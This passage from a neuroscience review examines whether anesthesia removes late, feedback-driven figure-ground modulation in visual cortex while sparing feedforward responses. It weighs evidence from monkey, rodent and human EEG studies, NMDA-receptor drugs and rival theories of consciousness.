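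Bassler, Emming and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex*, found something similar in mice. They measured calcium in the cells, which rises when a neuron fires. When one eye saw a striped pattern and the other saw a flashing patchwork, cells that preferred the stripes responded less than they did to the stripes alone. This happened both in awake mice and under isoflurane and xylazine, but it was stronger under the drugs.

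In a second experiment, the stripes stayed on for six seconds and the patchwork appeared only for the middle two. After the patchwork disappeared, responses recovered fully or partly in awake mice but did not recover under anesthesia. Bassler and colleagues suggest that isoflurane weakens the mutual excitation among neurons that would otherwise restore the response. This slightly resembles the 1998 result, since a basic response survives while something that develops later is lost. However, nobody knows whether mice experience this kind of competition between the eyes as people do, and both images occupy the same part of the visual field, so the experiment provides little evidence about long-range context.

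### A challenge from awake monkeys

In 2001 Andrew Rossi, Robert Desimone and Leslie Ungerleider reported that 98 of the 102 V1 neurons they tested in awake macaques showed no figure effect, whereas Lamme had reported one in almost every cell. If the effect is rare in awake monkeys, its absence under anesthesia in the 1998 study is weak evidence that anesthesia suppresses it.

The comparison within the 1998 experiment is still valid, because the same animals showed the modulation while awake and lost it under anesthesia. But Rossi and colleagues call into question how common the effect is, and so how much a theory of vision should rely on it.

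Later work mostly supports Lamme. Jasper Poort and colleagues (2016) recorded from V1 and V4 while monkeys did a task that required telling a texture figure from its background. They also recorded responses to uniform textures, so they could measure changes in the figure and background responses separately instead of only the difference between them. Responses to the figure first rose above the level for a uniform texture, and responses to the background later fell below it. Both changes were weakest in the middle layer of V1, which receives the signals from the eyes, and stronger in the layers that receive feedback.

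Poort's group included Roelfsema, Lamme's co-author, so its result is not a fully independent confirmation. But Zarella and Ts'o cite an optical imaging study in which Ariel Gilad and Hamutal Slovin also found a stronger V1 response to figures in awake monkeys performing a task. Having to find a figure may strengthen the effect, but it cannot be essential, since the monkeys in the 1998 experiment only had to keep their gaze still.

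### Drug, distance, timing and measure

| Effect that survives | Drugs | Where the pictures differ | Delay after the response begins | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line that stands out, macaque V1 (Nothdurft and colleagues) | Sufentanil | Around the central line | 15–20 ms | Spikes |
| Border ownership, macaque V1 (Zhu and colleagues) | Isoflurane, nitrous oxide | About 4 degrees away | 10–35 ms in earlier studies | Spikes |
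| Texture patch, macaque V1 and V2 (Zarella and Ts'o) | Thiopental | About 1 degree from the patch's center | Too slow to tell | Reflected light |
| Figure in a natural scene, macaque V4 (Yamane and colleagues) | Fentanyl | In and around the receptive field | 27 ms | Spikes |
| Competition between the eyes, macaque V1 (Bahmani and colleagues) | Isoflurane, fentanyl | Same place, other eye | Not measured | Pooled spikes |
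| Competition between the eyes, mouse visual cortex (Bassler and colleagues) | Isoflurane, xylazine | Same place, other eye | Not measured | Calcium |

Contextual effects appear under opioids, a barbiturate and an anesthetic gas, so the choice of drug does not obviously explain which effects survive. Light anesthesia does not seem to explain it either. Bahmani and colleagues used only 0.3% isoflurane alongside fentanyl, but Zhu and colleagues used 1–2% with nitrous oxide and still found border ownership. None of these groups showed the same figure to the same animals under two different anesthetics, so it remains possible that some drugs spare figure-ground modulation and others do not.

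Distance, Lamme's own criterion, predicts which effects survive anesthesia for most of the table but fails for border ownership. Timing is a better predictor, since every surviving effect with a known delay begins within about 35 ms of the neuron's first response, while the signal at the center of a figure takes about 55 ms. Measurements from different laboratories are also consistent. The delays that Nothdurft and colleagues reported imply that V1 cells start firing roughly 45–50 ms after a picture appears. Adding 55 ms gives about 100 ms, which is when Lamme saw the responses to figure and background diverge.

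Anesthesia may spare early context effects and remove late ones, regardless of how far the information has to travel. The timing evidence is weak, because the border-ownership delay was measured in awake monkeys and there is no usable timing data for texture patches under thiopental. Recording spikes from the same V1 neurons before and during anesthesia, with both a border-ownership display and a large texture figure, would show whether timing determines which effects survive.

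## Whether anesthesia acts mainly on feedback

Anesthesia might remove late context effects because it weakens feedback connections more than feedforward ones. Several later papers cite the 1998 study to support this wider claim.

Meuwese, van Loon and colleagues (2013), including Lamme, report in *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Impairs Feature Integration in Visual Perception* that the monkeys in the 1998 study were under isoflurane. They cite the study as showing that the drug suppressed figure-ground modulation and left feedforward activity unaffected. Raz, Grady and colleagues (2014) cite it in *Preferential effect of isoflurane on top-down vs. bottom-up pathways in sensory cortex* as evidence that anesthetics eliminate contextual modulation in V1, which they think feedback probably carries. Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) cite it in *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent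 processing* for the claim that anesthetics block feedback connections to V1.

The experiment does not fully support that last claim, since the drug could also have acted on horizontal connections or on arousal. The phrase "eliminate contextual modulation" is also too broad, because border ownership and several other context effects survive anesthesia. Raz and colleagues point out that none of the studies they cite, including the 1998 one, directly compared a drug's effects on the two kinds of pathway.

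### Recordings from surgical patients

Much of the human evidence comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. In *Preferential Inhibition of Frontal-to-Parietal Feedback Connectivity*, Ku, Lee and colleagues (2011) recorded EEG from 18 people having abdominal or breast surgery. Nine received propofol, an injected anesthetic, and nine inhaled sevoflurane.

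EEG does not show signals traveling along particular fibers, so Ku and colleagues inferred the direction of influence from how well activity in one region predicted later activity in another. They counted the frontal region, at the front of the brain, as influencing the parietal region, further back, if recent frontal activity helped predict later parietal activity beyond what recent parietal activity predicted alone. They called influence in this direction feedback and influence in the opposite direction feedforward.

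They measured the influence in two ways. One method, symbolic transfer entropy, takes three readings from a signal and records only which of six possible orders they come in, such as lowest, highest, middle. It then calculates how much the current order in the frontal signal changes the odds of each order appearing next in the parietal signal, after allowing for the parietal signal's own current order. The other method uses only the timing of the brain waves, not their height.

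While the patients were awake, feedback was stronger than feedforward influence. After they stopped responding to the command "open your eyes", feedback fell and the two became closer to equal. Feedforward influence did not change significantly when measured by wave timing, but it fell too when measured by symbolic transfer entropy, so the conclusion that anesthesia spared feedforward processing depends on the method.

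The inference is also indirect. If a third region, such as the thalamus, sent a signal that reached the frontal region slightly before the parietal one, frontal activity would predict parietal activity without causing it. Electrical signals also spread through the tissue between the brain and the electrodes, which can make regions appear connected when they are not. To check for one source of error, Ku and colleagues scrambled the timing of the waves but kept the amount of each frequency the same. The scrambled signals still produced some apparent influence, but it did not differ between the awake and anesthetized states, so it could not explain the drop in feedback.

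The study used only eight electrodes, none over the visual cortex at the back of the head, so it provides no direct evidence about feedback to V1. It shows a similar imbalance elsewhere in the brain, under two different drugs.

### Testing the two pathways separately

Raz and colleagues avoided the problem of inferring direction by choosing stimuli that reach the same patch of cortex by different routes. They implanted electrodes through the layers of the auditory cortex in ten rats. Tones, which reach this area mainly through the feedforward pathway from the thalamus, produced a response in the middle layers after about 12 ms. Flashes of light also produced a response, but through other cortical areas and less specialized parts of the thalamus. This response began after about 50 ms and was strongest in the deep layers.

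At 0.8–0.9% isoflurane, the rats lost the reflex that turns them upright, and this loss is a common sign of unconsciousness in rodents. The median response to tones rose to 184% of its awake size, while the median response to flashes fell to 1%. At 1.6% isoflurane, flashes often set off large bursts of activity, and the two pathways no longer differed significantly.

The drug might have weakened the flash response in the areas that send the signal, before it ever reached the auditory cortex. To find out, the researchers electrically stimulated each pathway in slices of mouse brain. These are the median responses, as a percentage of the response without the drug:

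| Isoflurane | Input from the thalamus | Input from other cortex |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 84% | 62% |
| 1% | 74% | 38% |
| 2% | 36% | 9% |

A slice has no connection to the brainstem systems that regulate arousal, so a loss of arousal cannot explain the difference. At least part of the effect must come from the drug acting on the cortex itself. But the highest dose removed almost two-thirds of the response to thalamic input, so it is too strong to say that the drug "spares feedforward processing".

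The experiments also grouped feedback from other cortical areas with input from the less specialized parts of the thalamus. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a review of 119 articles, describes a later study that separated them by using light to activate four pathways into mouse cortex. Isoflurane weakened cortical feedback more than it weakened feedforward input from other cortical areas or either kind of input from the thalamus. This is the most direct support for the wider claim, although it comes from mice and from outside the primary sensory areas.

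### How a drug could weaken feedback

One possible explanation is the shape of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. A pyramidal neuron in layer 5, deep in the cortex, has a long branch called the apical dendrite that reaches up to the surface. *The (Un)Conscious Mouse as a Model for Human Brain Functions* (Reimann and Niendorf, 2020) describes how feedback enters at the top of this branch and must travel down to the cell body to make the neuron fire.

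ECN Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* describes how Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum tested this link in mice by using light to activate the far end of the apical dendrites. This made the cell bodies fire strongly in awake mice, but not under any of three anesthetics.

A neuron in this state could still respond to feedforward input, which arrives lower on the cell, and so keep its tuning. It would lose the extra firing that feedback normally adds. That matches the 1998 result. However, Zhu and colleagues suspect that feedback produces the border-ownership signals that survive isoflurane. If they are right, the mechanism cannot block all feedback. The remaining feedback might reach V1 neurons by another route, or the block might be incomplete in monkeys.

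According to Kordas, the link between dendrite and cell body also depends on input from the thalamus and on chemicals that regulate the state of the cortex. A drug could therefore weaken feedback by acting on arousal systems as well as on the cortex. Lost arousal and lost feedback, the two explanations for the missing modulation in the 1998 monkeys, may be steps in the same process.

Another possible explanation involves the receptors for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory chemical messenger. AMPA receptors act quickly and can start a response, but NMDA receptors are slower and open only when the neuron is already partly active, so they amplify a response that other input has begun. Feedback acting through NMDA receptors could therefore strengthen the response to a figure without making neurons fire when nothing is in their receptive fields.

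In *Different glutamate receptors convey feedforward and recurrent processing in macaque V1* (2012), Matthew Self, Lamme, Roelfsema and colleagues applied drugs directly to V1 in monkeys. Blocking NMDA receptors reduced figure-ground modulation, while blocking AMPA receptors instead weakened the initial feedforward response. Both NMDA blockers reduced the modulation, even though one lowered overall activity and the other raised it, so a general weakening of the response cannot explain the reduction.

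Isoflurane acts on NMDA receptors, which may partly explain why the modulation disappeared in the 1998 experiment. It also acts on receptors for GABA, the main inhibitory neurotransmitter, so the NMDA effect need not be the main one.

The drugs did not stop the monkeys from detecting the figures. Meuwese and colleagues say this was expected, because the drugs reached only a small part of V1 and the figures were easy to see. Still, the experiment links NMDA receptors only to figure-ground modulation, not to seeing.

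### Ketamine and texture perception in awake people

Meuwese and colleagues tested whether ketamine, an anesthetic that mainly blocks NMDA receptors, affects perception at a dose too low to cause anesthesia. Twenty people took part, and the analysis included 16. Each had one session with ketamine and one with salt water, two weeks apart, and neither the participants nor the experimenters running the task were told which was which.

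On each trial, participants saw a screen of short horizontal lines with three diagonal lines in one part of it, and had to say whether the three diagonal lines formed a row or a column. A masking pattern appeared after a delay that shrank from 467 to 66 ms over the session. Participants also had to identify a letter, T or L, in the center of the screen, which kept their gaze there and served as a comparison task.

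Ketamine made people worse at both judging the texture (p = 0.002) and identifying the letter (p = 0.004), but it impaired their texture judgments more (p = 0.01). The researchers concluded that ketamine had disrupted the integration of visual features, possibly by reducing recurrent processing.

The researchers argued that the task's difficulty could not explain the result, because ketamine lowered performance by about the same amount at long and short delays. But lapses of attention could produce a similar pattern, since a person who misses the display will do badly whatever the delay. Participants felt more sedated on ketamine, and a third found it hard to concentrate. How sedated they felt did not predict how impaired they were, but 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Two-thirds also said their vision was less sharp, and every participant could tell which session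 had involved ketamine.

The study did not record brain activity, so it cannot show that recurrent processing had changed. Noorman and colleagues recorded EEG from people given memantine, another NMDA blocker with milder side effects. They showed people three notched discs that, when aligned, create the illusion of a triangle. Because seeing the triangle probably depends on feedback, they expected memantine to make it harder for a computer program to tell from the EEG whether the illusion was present. Instead, the program did better with memantine. This happened again in a second experiment with new participants, and memantine did not change how well people detected the triangle in either experiment.

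Noorman and colleagues suggest that memantine may act on different NMDA receptors from ketamine, or may make brain responses less variable and so easier to classify. Either way, blocking NMDA receptors does not simply switch off recurrent processing, and a drug's effect on one kind of receptor does not reliably predict its effect on feedback.

### Damage to feedforward processing

Other experiments have found that anesthesia disturbs feedforward signals even before they reach the cortex. Gosselin, Bagur and Bathellier (2024), in *Massive perturbation of sound representations by anesthesia in the auditory brainstem*, followed individual neurons at the first relay of the auditory system during wakefulness and under anesthesia. Anesthesia changed how strongly many neurons responded to sounds, and even whether their firing rose or fell. A program trained to identify sounds from the awake responses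 failed on the responses recorded under anesthesia. Yet the average strength of tuning hardly changed, which is why earlier studies had missed the effect.

The 1998 result rests on the pooled tuning of groups of cells. V1 may be more stable than the auditory brainstem, but normal tuning in a group does not prove that each cell was responding normally.

Anesthesia can also shorten feedforward signals. Kordas describes experiments in rats in which high concentrations of isoflurane reduced the thalamus's sustained response to whisker movement to a brief one at the start of the stimulus. If something similar happens in vision, late activity in the cortex could weaken partly because its input ends early, even if anesthesia has no special effect on feedback.

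Anesthesia may also stop signals from spreading forward through the cortex. Kordas reports that under propofol, primary auditory cortex kept responding to sounds after people or animals became unresponsive, while responses in higher areas weakened or disappeared. In macaques, researchers could still identify the sound from activity in auditory cortex, but areas further along responded weakly or not at all.

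These findings weaken Lamme's argument that the feedforward sweep can be intact in an unconscious brain, although he may be right about vision under some drugs. When signals no longer reach the higher areas, feedback from those areas would disappear too, and the loss of either the feedforward signals or the feedback could cause unconsciousness.

### Losing feedback while still conscious

If weakened feedback causes unconsciousness, it should not occur in a plainly conscious animal. Raz and colleagues found that 0.4% isoflurane cut the median response to light flashes in rat auditory cortex to about 2% of normal, although the rats were still active and responsive. Losing this particular feedback was therefore not enough to make them unresponsive. The rats might have lost the influence of vision on hearing while other recurrent processing continued.

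Something similar happens in people listening to patterns of sound. A sound can be novel because it differs from the one just before it, or because it breaks a pattern built up over many sequences. Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep* that propofol suppresses the brain's response to broken patterns at doses too low to cause unconsciousness. They suggest that a better sign of lost consciousness may be that areas outside auditory cortex stop responding when a sound differs from the one just before it.

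Ketamine at anesthetic doses is a more serious difficulty. It weakens frontal-to-parietal feedback much as propofol and sevoflurane do, and leaves feedforward influence relatively intact. *Top-down mechanisms of anesthetic-induced unconsciousness* (Mashour, 2014) treats this as evidence that lost feedback is the common cause of unconsciousness, since ketamine differs from the other drugs in most of its other effects. But Kordas describes a study in which people who became unresponsive on ketamine later reported vivid experiences, while those given propofol or xenon did not. If both findings hold for the same patients, weakened frontal-to-parietal feedback accompanies unresponsiveness but does not show that experience has stopped.

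Lamme's theory can accommodate this, because it concerns recurrent processing within the visual cortex, which ketamine might have left working. EEG from the frontal and parietal regions cannot show whether it did. But the theory's focus on the visual cortex also means that the frontal-to-parietal studies provide little support for it in particular.

Mashour also worked on the surgical-patient study and had applied for a patent on using such measures to assess consciousness. He acknowledges that lost feedback is so far only correlated with unconsciousness. More recent work supports this caution. Kordas reports that when researchers repeatedly woke sleeping or sedated people and asked about their experiences, none of the EEG measures they examined tracked only whether the person had been having an experience. Many also reflected whether the person was still aware of their surroundings.

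### What other theories predict

Even if anesthesia did cause unconsciousness by weakening feedback, several theories could explain why. Global workspace theory, the best-known rival to Lamme's, holds that information becomes conscious when it becomes available across the brain to systems for memory, decision-making and speech. This sharing depends on long-range connections, including feedback from frontal and parietal areas, so a drug that cut those connections would abolish consciousness on this theory too.

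Mashour lists global workspace theory alongside three others that give a central role to feedback or to communication across large networks. Noorman and colleagues likewise write that different theories share a requirement for recurrent processing. They cite a 2020 review of global workspace theory by Mashour, Roelfsema, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Stanislas Dehaene. Roelfsema, one of Lamme's co-authors, has therefore also helped to set out the rival theory.

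Lamme thinks recurrent processing that stays within the visual cortex can be enough for a person to see something. According to global workspace theory, the person sees nothing until the information spreads more widely. The anesthetized monkeys lacked figure-ground modulation in V1, and information presumably didn't spread more widely in their brains either, so both theories predict that they saw nothing.

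Researchers could learn more by looking for a dose at which the visual cortex still shows figure-ground modulation but no longer exchanges signals with the frontal and parietal regions. They could then wake people and ask what they had seen. Reports of the figure would favor Lamme, but a failure to report it would be harder to interpret, because anesthetics also impair memory and Lamme could again reply that the person had forgotten it.
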